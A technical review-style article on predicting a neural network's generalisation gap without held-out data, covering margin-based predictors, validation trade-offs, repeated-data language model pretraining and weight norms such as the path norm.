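# Predicting a neural network's generalisation gap without held-out data, and its use in architecture search and as a training regulariser

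## The generalisation gap and why one would predict it without held-out data

Training adjusts a neural network's numerical weights until its answers on a set of examples are mostly right, but the people who train it care about its answers on new examples. The network's generalisation gap is its performance on the training data minus its performance on new data from the same source. Researchers usually measure the gap with a held-out set of labelled examples, which they keep out of training and use only to measure or compare models. Since the late 2010s, a number of researchers have tried to predict the gap without a held-out set, using the trained network and its training data, mostly to choose between network architectures or to penalise a large predicted gap during training.

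### Training loss, true loss and the gap

A loss function $\ell$ assigns a penalty to each answer; the simplest gives 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For a network $f$ and a training set $S$ of $n$ labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$, the training loss is the average penalty on the examples the network learned from:

$$L_S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

The true loss is the average penalty over the whole distribution $D$ from which the examples came:

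$$L_D(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

The generalisation gap is $L_D(f) - L_S(f)$. For accuracy the order is reversed, so the gap is training accuracy minus accuracy on new data. A network that classifies 100% of its training images and 86% of new ones correctly has a gap of 14 percentage points.

Nobody can compute the true loss, because only samples from $D$ are available. In the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) rearrange the definition of the gap to show that the true loss equals the training loss plus the gap, an identity they call tautological but important. Modern networks often reach a training loss of almost zero, and the gap then makes up nearly all of the true loss.

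A small gap does not mean that a network is accurate, however. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) stress in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the gap is only the difference between the two errors, which can both be large. A classifier that guesses among ten equally common classes gets about 10% right on both training and new examples, so its gap is roughly zero. The definition also covers only new examples from the same distribution as the training data, which excludes patients from a different hospital or photographs from a different camera.

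Training loss would be an unbiased estimate of true loss if the network were fixed before looking at $S$. But training searches a huge set of possible networks for one that fits $S$ well. As the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains, the selected network's loss on $S$ is therefore a biased estimate of its true loss.

How large the bias can get became clear with an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, replaced every training label with a random one, and trained ordinary image classifiers on the result with unchanged settings. Random labels leave nothing to learn, so accuracy on new images can only be at chance. The networks fitted them anyway. These are their results without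 the usual regularisers, the terms or procedures that people add to training to improve performance on new data:

| Network | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | true | 100.0% | 85.75% | 14.25 |
| Inception (convolutional) | random | 100.0% | 9.78% | 90.22 |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | true | 100.0% | 76.07% | 23.93 |
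| AlexNet (convolutional) | random | 99.82% | 9.86% | 89.96 |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | true | 100.0% | 52.39% | 47.61 |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | random | 100.0% | 10.48% | 89.52 |

On ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels without retuning.

In the table, Inception and the fully connected network both have perfect training accuracy with true labels, but their accuracies on new images differ by 33 points. The same Inception network, with the same optimiser and number of examples, has a gap of 14 or 90 points depending only on the labels. Any number that depends only on the architecture and optimiser is the same in both cases, so it cannot predict the gap. A predictor has to use the trained weights, the labels, or both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points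 out that the experiment shows that explanations based on the architecture alone are usually too weak, not that deep networks cannot generalise.

### What holding data out costs

Practitioners therefore split their labelled data into three sets. They fit the weights on the training set, use the validation set to make choices such as the architecture or when to stop training, and evaluate the final model on the test set, after which they make no more changes to it. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied researchers, states that any examples used to decide when to stop training are development data, whatever they are called.

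Suppose a laboratory has 5,000 labelled examples and holds out 1,000. If the network gets 90% of the 1,000 right, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points, so the true accuracy plausibly lies between 88% and 92%. Holding out these examples also reduces the training data by a fifth.

Choosing between two networks on the same 1,000 examples is only a little easier. If exactly one network is right on 6% of the examples, the standard error of the difference in their accuracies is about 0.77 points, and a network that is truly half a point better will score lower about one time in four. Halving either standard error takes four times as many held-out examples, which would leave 1,000 for training.

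Large datasets need only a small fraction held out. Someone with 500,000 examples can hold out 1% of them and know the accuracy to within about 0.4 percentage points. With a small dataset, even a larger fraction may contain too few examples to be informative. The biomedical guide works through a case in which a 15% holdout contains 18 patients. About three of them should have the condition, but by chance the split may include only one. A classifier that misses that patient and gets the rest right scores 94.4% (17 of 18), even though there is almost no evidence that it can detect the condition.

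### The case for a gap predictor

A gap predictor is a function that estimates the generalisation gap of a trained network without labelled held-out data for that network. Yak, Gonzalvo and Mazzawi (2019), in *Towards Task and Architecture-Independent Generalization Gap Predictors*, write it as

$$\hat g(f, S) \approx g(f, S, D)$$

The true gap on the right depends on the distribution; the predictor on the left gets only the network and its training set.

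Yak and his co-authors, all at Google Research, give four uses for an accurate predictor. It would remove the need for a held-out set. It would make neural architecture search easier, which automatically chooses a network's structure from a defined set of candidates and has to compare a great many networks to do so. It might lead theorists to better complexity measures, which are numbers computed from a network and its training data that should rise with the gap. It could also act as a regulariser, a term in the training loss that pushes the network away from weights with a large predicted gap.

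A year later, Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) made a similar case in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, which invited researchers to submit complexity measures to a public contest. They write that architecture search normally needs a validation set, and that when data are scarce it is wasteful to use valuable examples for choosing a model. They add that a measure used as a regulariser must be differentiable, so that training can reduce it by gradient descent.

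The four purposes have separate justifications. Theorists would want a good complexity measure even if held-out data were plentiful, as evidence about why some networks generalise and others do not. A held-out set is least suited to regularisation, because once a training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on validation examples, those examples have become training data and their loss is biased like any other training loss. The value of the other two, saving data and speeding up search, depends on how much data or time they save.

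In *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2025) argue that validation takes labelled data away from training and gives little indication of which training examples cause poor generalisation. They instead measure how closely the direction in which each training example would move the final layer's weights aligns with the weights themselves. On ImageNet, this added about 2.5 seconds to each epoch, while a single evaluation on a 1% validation set took 16 seconds. They report that using this measure to decide when to stop training gives test accuracy equal to or better than that of most validation-based stopping rules.

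There is also some evidence that a method without held-out labels can choose better than a small, noisy holdout. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) compares the two on the choice between models large enough to fit their training data exactly. The validation sets had 113 to 359 examples, and their labels were corrupted by the same process as the training labels. When the label errors were spread evenly over the classes, the method without held-out labels picked models whose error was on average 0.10 percentage points above that of the best available. The figure was 0.31 points for selection on the full validation set and 0.94 for selection on 40 validation examples. The full validation set was thus only 0.21 points worse than the method without held-out labels, even in conditions very unfavourable to a holdout.

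### The case for holding data out anyway

A fresh test set gives an unbiased estimate of any network's true loss, without requiring a theory of why networks generalise. The estimate's error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded quantities, the chance that a fixed network's true error rate exceeds its rate on 1,000 fresh examples by more than 3.9 points is at most 5%. A gap predictor has no comparable guarantee for kinds of network that its designers did not try, and the natural way to check its accuracy on them is with held-out data. Hardt and Recht remark that if theory offered a usable guarantee, there would hardly be any need for held-out data.

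K-fold cross-validation can also recover much of the lost data. It divides the examples into k parts, trains k times with a different part left out each time, and averages the results. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes the method as using all the available data but requiring k training runs. With five parts, each of the laboratory's 5,000 examples is used for testing once. The simple formula then gives a standard error of 0.42 points instead of 0.95, although the real uncertainty is somewhat larger because the five networks share most of their training data.

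The laboratory can then train a final network on all 5,000. This takes six training runs instead of one, and, as the biomedical guide cautions, the final network has not been independently tested. Because it learned from more data than each of the five tested networks, the estimate will usually be pessimistic.

A validation set becomes less reliable with reuse, because each choice people make from its scores leaks a little information about it into the next model. Hardt and Recht show that this effect can be severe in principle. If someone fixes $k$ models in advance and tests them all on $n$ examples, the largest error among the estimates grows only like $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. If each model may depend on the scores of the earlier ones, that error can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$, so the estimates have no guarantee once $k$ reaches about $n$.

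In practice, repeated use has made test sets only slightly less reliable. Researchers often evaluate models on popular test sets tens of thousands of times. Yet when researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by the original procedure, all the models lost accuracy, but their ranking, which is what model selection needs, stayed largely the same.

A gap predictor is most useful in a fairly narrow range of cases, where labelled examples are few and each training run takes too much compute to repeat five times. Researchers who have plenty of labels can hold some out with little loss of training data, or, if training takes little compute, they can mostly rely on cross-validation.

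### What "without held-out data" can mean

Methods that predict the gap without held-out data differ considerably in what other data they need. Some use only the network's weights, so anyone can apply them to a published network whose training data are private. Most also need the training examples and their labels. In the 2020 competition, for example, the submitted code received a trained network and its training set and returned a single number.

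Some methods also require new unlabelled inputs and use, for example, the network's confidence on them. This helps when images are plentiful but doctors have little time to label them. However, someone still has to collect new data from the right distribution.

One way to predict a network's gap is to fit a predictor to a pool of other networks. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, trained many networks, measured each one's gap on test data, and fitted a formula that predicts the gap from statistics of a network's behaviour on its training set. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Neural Networks* (Jiang, 2019) describes 756 such networks that Google later released. The convolutional networks in that release have gaps of 1% to 35% on CIFAR-10. Yak and colleagues fitted their predictors to about 400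 networks for a single dataset, and to about 8,000 when they pooled several datasets.

Once fitted, a predictor of this kind has the form $\hat g(f, S)$, since its only inputs are the network and its training set. But fitting it required labelled test data. If the networks in the pool were trained on the same task as the new one, someone already had a test set for that task and could have run the new network on it in seconds. The predictor saves held-out data only if it still works on a dataset that was not used for the pool, and it saves much effort in an architecture search only if it still works on architectures that were not in the pool.

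### Predicting the size, ranking the models, proving a bound

Predictors can also be judged on different things, either how well they rank networks by gap or how closely they estimate the size of each gap. For example, three networks might have true gaps of 5, 10 and 20 points. A predictor that puts them at 15, 20 and 30 ranks them perfectly, so its Kendall rank correlation, which runs from -1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one, is 1. But each estimate is 10 points too high, and its R squared, the share of the variation in the gaps that it accounts for, is about -1.6, far worse than the 0 it would get by predicting the average gap for all three. A second predictor puts them at 8, 7 and 20. Its R squared is 0.85, but it swaps the two networks with the smallest gaps, so its rank correlation is only 0.33. An architecture search would do better with the first predictor, while someone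 who has to state the error rate of a network in use would need the second.

A third kind of result is a proved upper bound on the gap. It holds with high probability under stated assumptions, but it may be too loose to be useful, just as knowing that the error rate is at most 100% doesn't help distinguish the three networks. Classical theory bounds the gap for every function an architecture can express at once, and Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that modern networks can express so many functions that these bounds become vacuous. PAC-Bayes bounds depend instead on how far training has moved the network from a starting distribution over weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* reports that they give informative guarantees for networks about the size used on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

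Comparisons between the three kinds can be unfair. Jiang and colleagues found in 2018 that their fitted formula predicted gaps much better than published bounds, but they conceded in a footnote that the bounds were designed to be provable, not to have a low expected error. The competition organisers viewed loose bounds more favourably, because a measure that is far too large for every network can still be informative if it ranks the networks correctly, and their contest only required a ranking.

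Ranking networks by their gap matches ranking them by performance only when they all have the same training accuracy. The organisers roughly ensured this, mostly by training every network to nearly 100% training accuracy. A search procedure that stops training its candidates early cannot assume this, so it has to add each candidate's training loss to its gap.

### Where the gap is large today

The gap is large when the dataset is small relative to the model and training passes over it many times. It tends to be small when the model sees each example about once. In single-pass training every batch is new, so the loss on that batch, measured just before the weights are updated, is an unbiased estimate of the current network's true loss. The training curve therefore already provides a held-out measurement, and a gap predictor adds little. Hardt and Recht prove a corresponding theorem for linear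 models, which bounds the true loss after one pass without using the training loss.

A small gap after one pass is commonly observed but not guaranteed. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) constructs artificial worst-case problems in which a single pass leads to a low true loss while the loss on the examples already seen stays high, so the gap is large but in the reverse of the usual direction.

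Language models are the main example of single-pass training, but developers are moving away from it. Min (2026) observes in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* that most pretraining has assumed one pass over a large body of web text, but that the supply of good human writing is finite while computing power keeps growing. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 have therefore measured what happens when a model is trained on the same text repeatedly.

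Repeating the training data a few times does little harm. In *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), every validation curve falls until the end of training with four passes over the data, but with 128 passes the models trained mainly on ordinary next-word prediction clearly overfit. Somewhere in between, the loss on new text starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) find that this rise starts at about 9 to 14 passes for collections of 10 to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Their theory also predicts that when data is reused only a little, training behaves as though all of it were fresh. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that the rise starts at pass 16 of 100.

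Ignoring the generalisation gap can lead to much worse performance on unseen data. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) reports that, in training on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text, validation loss reached its minimum of roughly 4.9 nats per token (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) within about five passes over the data, then rose to 7.6 or more by pass 32.

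The turning point comes sooner for larger models and later with more unique text, as *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) found for models that fill in masked text instead of predicting the next word. It also depends heavily on the training recipe. Min trained models on a fixed pool of one billion tokens, tuning the batch size and then other settings. This moved the best stopping point of a model with 1.5 billion weights from pass 8 to pass 20 and then to pass 32. For a model a tenth of that size, it moved from pass 40 to pass 112 and then to pass 240.

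Min's runs also show that training loss can be a poor guide to choosing batch size in ordinary training, without random labels. Late in training, the 1.5-billion-weight model had a lower training loss with batches of 16 or 512 sequences than with batches of 64, but a higher loss on new text.

Even the loss on new text is an imperfect measure of what people want from a language model. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* notes that task performance typically starts to decline much later than validation loss starts to rise.

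Repeated passes over the same text thus bring the gap back to language models, but held-out text still needs no annotators, because the label for a piece of text is the next word. Min set aside 100 million tokens to keep the measurement precise, while earlier studies of the same question managed with 4 or 10 million, at most 1% of a one-billion-token pool. The economic argument for a gap predictor is stronger for a medical classifier with a few thousand expert labels than for a language model on its twentieth reading of the same text.

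## Predicting the gap from distances to the decision boundary

The best-known gap predictor uses margins, the distances from training examples to the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. An example far from the boundary can change a lot, for instance through noise, before the network misclassifies it. So a network with large margins on its training data may make fewer mistakes on new data. Theorists had long known of such a link for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier with simpler boundaries.

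Margins can also differ between networks that have the same training accuracy. Jiang and colleagues compare three convolutional networks that all classify nearly 100% of their CIFAR-10 training images correctly, but only 55.2%, 70.6% and 85.1% of the test images. At the hidden layers, the networks with higher test accuracy have larger margins on the training images, once the distances have a common scale. At the input layer, their margins are slightly smaller.

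### Estimating the distance

A classifier computes a score $f_i(x)$ for each class $i$ and answers with the highest. The boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ consists of the points where $f_i(x) = f_j(x)$. In a deep network this is a curved surface in a space with thousands of dimensions, so computing the exact distance to it is intractable. Jiang and colleagues borrow an approximation from earlier work on a training loss that enlarges margins. It treats the difference between the two scores as if it changed at a constant rate in every direction. The shortest route to a tie then runs straight down the gradient of that difference, and its length is

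$$d(x^l) = \frac{f_i(x^l) - f_j(x^l)}{\lVert \nabla_{x^l} f_i(x^l) - \nabla_{x^l} f_j(x^l) \rVert_2}$$

Here $i$ is the correct class and $j$ is the highest-scoring other class. If the correct class leads by 4 and a step of one unit in the steepest direction reduces the lead by 2, the boundary is about 2 units away. Jiang and colleagues leave out misclassified examples, which have negative distances.

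Here $x^l$ is the output of layer $l$, and $x^0$ is the input. The formula works at any layer because the layers up to that point extract features and the remaining layers classify them. Jiang and colleagues apply it at the input and three evenly spaced hidden layers, so networks of any depth give the same number of measurements.

### Why the distances need normalising

Distances at a hidden layer depend on the scale of the weights, which can change without affecting the network's answers. For example, a network might have two layers of weights with a ReLU between them, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If the hidden layer's output for a training image is (5, 1) and the correct class leads by 3 × 5 − 4 × 1 = 11, the gradient of the lead is (3, −4). This gradient has length 5, so the distance to the boundary is 11/5 = 2.2.

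If we now multiply the first layer's weights (and any biases) by 10 and divide the second layer's weights by 10, the hidden output becomes (50, 10), because multiplying a ReLU's input by 10 multiplies its output by 10. The lead is still 0.3 × 50 − 0.4 × 10 = 11, and the network gives the same answer as before to every input. But the gradient is now (0.3, −0.4), with length 0.5, so the distance grows to 22.

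Jiang and colleagues correct for this by measuring how widely the layer's outputs spread over the $n$ training examples. They add up the variances of all the coordinates, a quantity they call the total variation:

$$\nu(x^l) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \lVert x^l_k - \bar{x}^l \rVert_2^2$$

where $\bar{x}^l$ is the average output. They then divide each distance by $\sqrt{\nu(x^l)}$. If this root was 4 in the original network, it is 40 in the rescaled one, and the normalised margin is 0.55 in both.

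### From distances to a predicted gap

Each layer now has one normalised margin for every correctly classified training example, which can mean 50,000 numbers. Jiang and colleagues reduce them to the five that describe a box plot: the median, the first and third quartiles, and two fences, which lie 1.5 times the interquartile range beyond the quartiles. Four layers with five statistics each give 20 numbers, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_{20}$. The predicted gap is a linear function of their logarithms:

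$$\hat g = b + \sum_{m=1}^{20} a_m \log \theta_m$$

Because of the logarithm, doubling a statistic changes the predicted gap by the same amount whatever the statistic's initial value. Ordinary least squares sets the constant $b$ and the 20 coefficients to the values that minimise the sum of $(\hat g - g)^2$ over a pool of trained networks.

The $g$ in that sum is each network's gap measured on a test set, so every coefficient depends on held-out data. The fit does not require larger margins to correspond to smaller gaps. In the regression for CIFAR-100, the third quartile and the upper fence at the first hidden layer have large coefficients of opposite sign, although the fence is calculated from the quartile and the two normally rise together. Coefficients like these can fit one pool of networks very well, but they are hard to interpret and may not fit another pool.

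### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Jiang and colleagues tested the predictor on three pools of networks. The first had 216 nine-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the second had 216 residual networks (32 layers, with shortcut connections between them) trained on the same dataset. The third had 324 residual networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The networks in a pool differ in settings such as width, weight penalty and data augmentation. The researchers fitted the regression to nine tenths of a pool, computed R squared on the remaining tenth, and averaged over ten such splits.

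| Input to the regression | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 statistics | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Without normalisation | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Without the logarithm | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Best single layer | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Margins from a 2017 bound | 0.70 | not tested | not tested |

The bound in the last row, by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, uses only the margins at the output layer, divided by a measure of the size of the weights. For a fair comparison, Jiang and colleagues also fitted a regression to the same five statistics of those margins. Two other margin-based measures from earlier papers had a negative R squared in all three pools, which means they predicted the gap less accurately than guessing the average every time.

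Normalisation helps less than the ReLU example might suggest, presumably because ordinary training does not rescale layers so drastically. The choice of layers matters more. Of the four single layers, the last hidden one gives the best result in both CIFAR-10 pools but the worst on CIFAR-100, where it reaches 0.53, compared with 0.94 for the first hidden layer. Input margins alone account for 2% of the variation among the residual networks on CIFAR-10.

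Even an R² of 0.90 leaves sizeable errors in the predicted gap. The typical error is √(1 − R²) times the standard deviation of the gaps, which is about 20% of the standard deviation for an R² of 0.96, 32% for 0.90 and 44% for 0.81.

The spread of the gaps also affects the result. Gaps range from 1 to 75 points in the CIFAR-100 pool, but only from 6 to 13.5 points among the residual networks on CIFAR-10, where the predictor does worst. Jiang and colleagues found it hard to produce small gaps with standard training, so they gave some of the convolutional networks weight penalties heavy enough to lower their training accuracy. Part of the predictor's success may come from detecting networks that never fitted their training data, which is already clear from the training accuracy.

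A single regression for all 756 networks still has an R squared of 0.93, which suggested that one formula could cover several datasets and architectures. But the networks in each test split came from the same three pools as those used for fitting, so the experiment did not show how well the formula would work on a new dataset.

### Predicting gaps on new datasets

Yak and colleagues ran the missing test. They needed many datasets, so they generated small artificial ones in which a network has to tell which of two interleaved spirals a point in the plane belongs to. They made 27 kinds of dataset, with one to three loops, three levels of noise and 50, 100 or 200 training points, and drew five random versions of each. On each version, they trained networks with 100 combinations of structure and training settings, up to 13,500 networks in all. The networks were tiny, with one to four hidden layers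 of at most 16 units. Because new points were easy to generate, they could measure each network's accuracy on a million of them.

They summarised the margins at every layer with five percentiles and compared three predictors. A linear regression and a small feed-forward network both used the sum of each percentile over the layers. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, read the percentiles layer by layer, so it could handle networks of any depth.

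| Predictor | R², one predictor per kind of spiral | R², one predictor for all kinds | R², kinds of spiral left out of the fit | Average error on those (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.956 | 0.390 | 0.338 | 6.6 |
| Feed-forward | 0.965 | 0.502 | 0.464 | 6.0 |
| Recurrent | 0.959 | 0.584 | 0.555 | 5.6 |

With a separate predictor for each kind of spiral, the average error was about 2 points. It hardly rose for combinations of structure and settings not used to fit the predictors. The predictors therefore worked well on new architectures of this simple type, but poorly on new datasets.

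However, most of the drop in R squared occurs even without new datasets. Replacing the 27 linear predictors with a single one lowers R squared from 0.956 to 0.390, even though every kind of spiral is in the pool. Leaving some kinds out lowers it by only another 0.05. The main difficulty seems to be that the same margins correspond to different gaps on different datasets. Yak and colleagues point out that tightly coiled spirals lie closer together than loose ones, so networks trained on tight spirals tend to have smaller margins at the input, however well they generalise.

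Each separate predictor also had its own constant term, fitted to measured gaps on one kind of spiral, so it got the typical gap there roughly right before using any margins. Yak and colleagues computed one R squared over the predictions for all 27 kinds of spiral together, so some of the 0.956 must come from these constant terms. A new task has no measured gaps to fit such a term to, and the typical gap is what one would want to predict.

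An average error of 5.6 points is what about 19 held-out examples would give for a network with a true accuracy of 90%, or about 50 examples for one with a true accuracy of 50%. Not having to hold out those examples matters to someone with only 50 labelled points, but makes little difference to a laboratory with 5,000. The datasets left out of the fit were also still spirals, and applying a predictor fitted on CIFAR-10 networks to medical scans would involve a much larger change in the data.

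Yak and colleagues also predicted test accuracy directly. R squared on unseen datasets was much higher than for the gap, at 0.802 for the recurrent network, but that network's average error was also a point larger, at 6.6 points. Test accuracy varies more than the gap does, so R squared can be higher even when the error is larger.

Noise in the training data also makes margins hard to compare across datasets. In *The Missing Margin*, Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023) corrupted a fifth of the MNIST training set, either by giving images wrong labels or by keeping the labels and replacing the images with random noise. The networks fitted nearly all of these examples, and in both cases the corrupted examples had much smaller margins than the clean ones. But the wrong labels clearly raised the error on new images, while the noise images barely affected it. A lower average margin can therefore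 mean worse generalisation or just some odd but harmless training examples. Theunissen and colleagues conclude that average margins can be compared fairly only between networks whose training sets contain similar shares of such examples.

### Margins on a wider range of image networks

Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, repeated the regression on the 550 networks from the 2020 competition. The networks form eight sets. Those within a set were trained on the same image dataset but differ in structure and settings. All 550 reach at least 99% training accuracy, so networks that failed to fit their training data cannot inflate a predictor's score. Mouton fitted a separate regression for each set on two thirds of its networks and tested it on the rest.

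With all five statistics from the hidden layers, R squared ranged from −0.846 to 0.957 across the sets of networks. Some sets were too small to fit so many coefficients. In the worst case, which also included the input layer, fitting 20 statistics to 21 networks gave an average R squared of about −2,200. When Mouton kept only the third quartile and the upper fence, R squared was above zero for every set. Six of the eight sets had values between 0.63 and 0.93, and the other two had 0.38 and 0.30. Mouton attributes the two low values to the small differences between the networks in those sets, whose test accuracies span only about 7 and 3 points.

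One can also drop the regression and rank the networks by their average margin, which requires no measured gaps. How well this ranking matches test accuracy depends heavily on the layer where the margin is measured. Averaged over the eight sets, Kendall's rank correlation between margin and test accuracy was 0.51 for the first hidden layer, 0.35 for the last and 0.24 for the input. In one set, trained on the CINIC-10 dataset, it was 0.80 for the first layer and 0.11 for the last. In a CIFAR-10 set the last layer did better, with 0.83 against 0.58, so one cannot know which layer to use without test data.

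The average over three evenly spaced layers gave a correlation of only 0.37, although the regressions on those layers had worked well for most sets of networks. The regression evidently uses measured test accuracy to find a suitable weighting of layers and statistics for each set. Much of the original method's predictive power thus depends on the test sets used to fit it.

Measuring the distances more accurately raised the average correlation for the first hidden layer only from 0.51 to 0.53. Mouton tried this because the simple formula assumes that scores change at a constant rate, and the resulting errors might have explained the failures. The more accurate measurements came from an iterative method that moves each example step by step until it reaches the boundary, which took about 14 days of computation on one graphics processor. The simple formula was accurate only for examples close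 to the boundary, and could be too high or too low for the others.

The failures are not limited to any one training setting either. One such setting is the rate of dropout, a regulariser that switches off random units during training. Among networks that differed only in this rate, first-layer margins ranked those trained on photographs of house numbers almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.96. For networks trained on photographs of flowers, the average correlation was −0.53.

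### Input margins in selected directions

Unlike hidden margins, input margins require no choice of layer and no correction for scale, because all networks for a task share the same input space. However, Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, argue that ordinary input margins predict poorly because the shortest path to the boundary usually leads away from anything that resembles real data. For example, the border pixels in MNIST are black in every training image. A network may change its answer when those pixels are brightened, but this does not happen in test images.

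Their remedy is to measure the distance only along the directions in which the training images vary most. They find these with principal component analysis and keep between three and eight per dataset. If the rows of a matrix $P$ are the chosen directions, the estimate becomes

$$d_P(x) = \frac{f_i(x) - f_j(x)}{\lVert P\,(\nabla_x f_i(x) - \nabla_x f_j(x)) \rVert_2}$$

The score difference is unchanged, but the formula uses only the part of the gradient that lies in the chosen directions. Mouton and colleagues apply the formula repeatedly, in small steps, until the distance converges. They call the result a constrained margin and average it over up to 5,000 training images. The table compares its rank correlations with those of ordinary margins and also gives the R squared of Mouton's regressions, which use two statistics per hidden layer.

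| Training data | R², regression on hidden layers | Rank correlation, input margin | Rank correlation, first hidden layer | Rank correlation, constrained margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| House numbers | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| CINIC-10, without batch normalisation | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
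| Flowers | 0.72 | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Pets | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Clothing | 0.30 | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.66 |

Constrained margins don't need a pool of networks with known gaps, and they rank the networks better than first-layer margins do in six of the eight sets. They also do reasonably well on pets and clothing, where the regressions were weakest, so the small differences between those networks are at least partly predictable. Mouton and colleagues developed the method on the first four sets in the table and did not tune it on the other four, where the average correlation is slightly higher (0.68). A correlation of 0.66 means the measure puts about 83% of pairs of networks in the right order.

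The method has trouble comparing networks of different depths. In the first CIFAR-10 set, margin and accuracy are clearly related among networks with two convolutional layers and among those with six, but the two groups lie on separate lines, so a margin that indicates good accuracy at one depth may not do so at the other. This is a problem for architecture search, where depth is one of the first things to vary. For the CINIC-10 networks without batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, Mouton and colleagues could not trace the poor result to any single setting.

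### Margins in other kinds of classifier

Researchers have also tested margins on quantum classifiers, which replace some or all of a network's layers with adjustable quantum circuits. *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) found in its experiments that the median margin followed the gap more closely than a count of effective parameters did. *Margin-Based Generalization for Quantum Machine Learning with Classical Data Encoding* (2026) also ranks the inverse of the margin first among its measures, using a score for how much information a measure gives about the gap once the training settings are known. This ranking means little, because the score with the median margin is only about 0.005, where 1 would be perfect.

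In image forensics, Simon de Kergunic, Abecidan and colleagues (2025), in *Maximiser la marge pour une détection robuste des photomontages*, trained the same detector of doctored photographs 200 times with different settings to see which versions would still work after the pictures had been sharpened, denoised or compressed. The gap here differs from the usual one because the processed images no longer come from the same distribution as the training data. Detectors with larger margins on the training images tended to lose less accuracy across 20 kinds of processing, while those with higher accuracy on unprocessed test images tended to lose more. The paper therefore recommends training several versions and keeping the one with the largest margins. To compare versions, it adds up simple statistics of the margins instead of fitting a regression, which avoids having to measure a gap on processed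 images first. The layer matters here too, as only margins at the first and last layers were related to the loss of accuracy.

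## Predicting the gap from weights, loss surfaces, representations and synthetic data

Margins describe where the decision boundary lies relative to the training examples. Researchers have also tried to predict the gap from the size of the weights, how small changes to the weights affect the training loss, how hidden layers group the training images, and the network's accuracy on synthetic images. The 2020 competition compared several such methods on the same networks.

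### Weight norms and the path norm

For linear classifiers, theorists can bound the gap using the size of the weights, regardless of how many there are. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) examines several ways to do the same for deep networks. One is to multiply together the Frobenius norms of all the layers, where a layer's Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

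Like unnormalised margins, this product can change when the network's answers do not. For example, a network with one input, two hidden ReLU units and one output might have weights of 1 and 2 into the hidden units and 3 and 4 out of them. The two layers have norms of √5 and 5, so the product is 11.2. If we multiply the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the output stays the same for every input, but the product rises to 40.9.

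The path norm avoids this problem. A path runs from an input to an output through one unit in each layer. The path norm multiplies the weights along each path, squares the results, adds them up over all paths and takes the square root:

$$\lVert w \rVert_{\text{path}} = \sqrt{\sum_{\text{paths } p} \; \prod_{w_e \in p} w_e^2}$$

In the example, the two paths have products of 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 4 = 8 both before and after the change, so the path norm stays at √(3² + 8²) = √73, or about 8.5. A large network has too many paths to list. But if we square every weight, leave out the biases and feed in an input of ones, the outputs add up to the sum of the squared path products, and the square root of that sum is the path norm.

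The path norm still depends on the scale of the network's scores. Doubling every weight in a three-layer ReLU network without biases multiplies all the scores by eight but leaves every predicted class unchanged. Training also tends to increase the scores, because cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, approaches zero only as the scores grow without limit. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that an uncorrected norm mostly reflects how far training went. They therefore divide the squared norm by the square of the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, and use the margin that about 95% of the training examples exceed.

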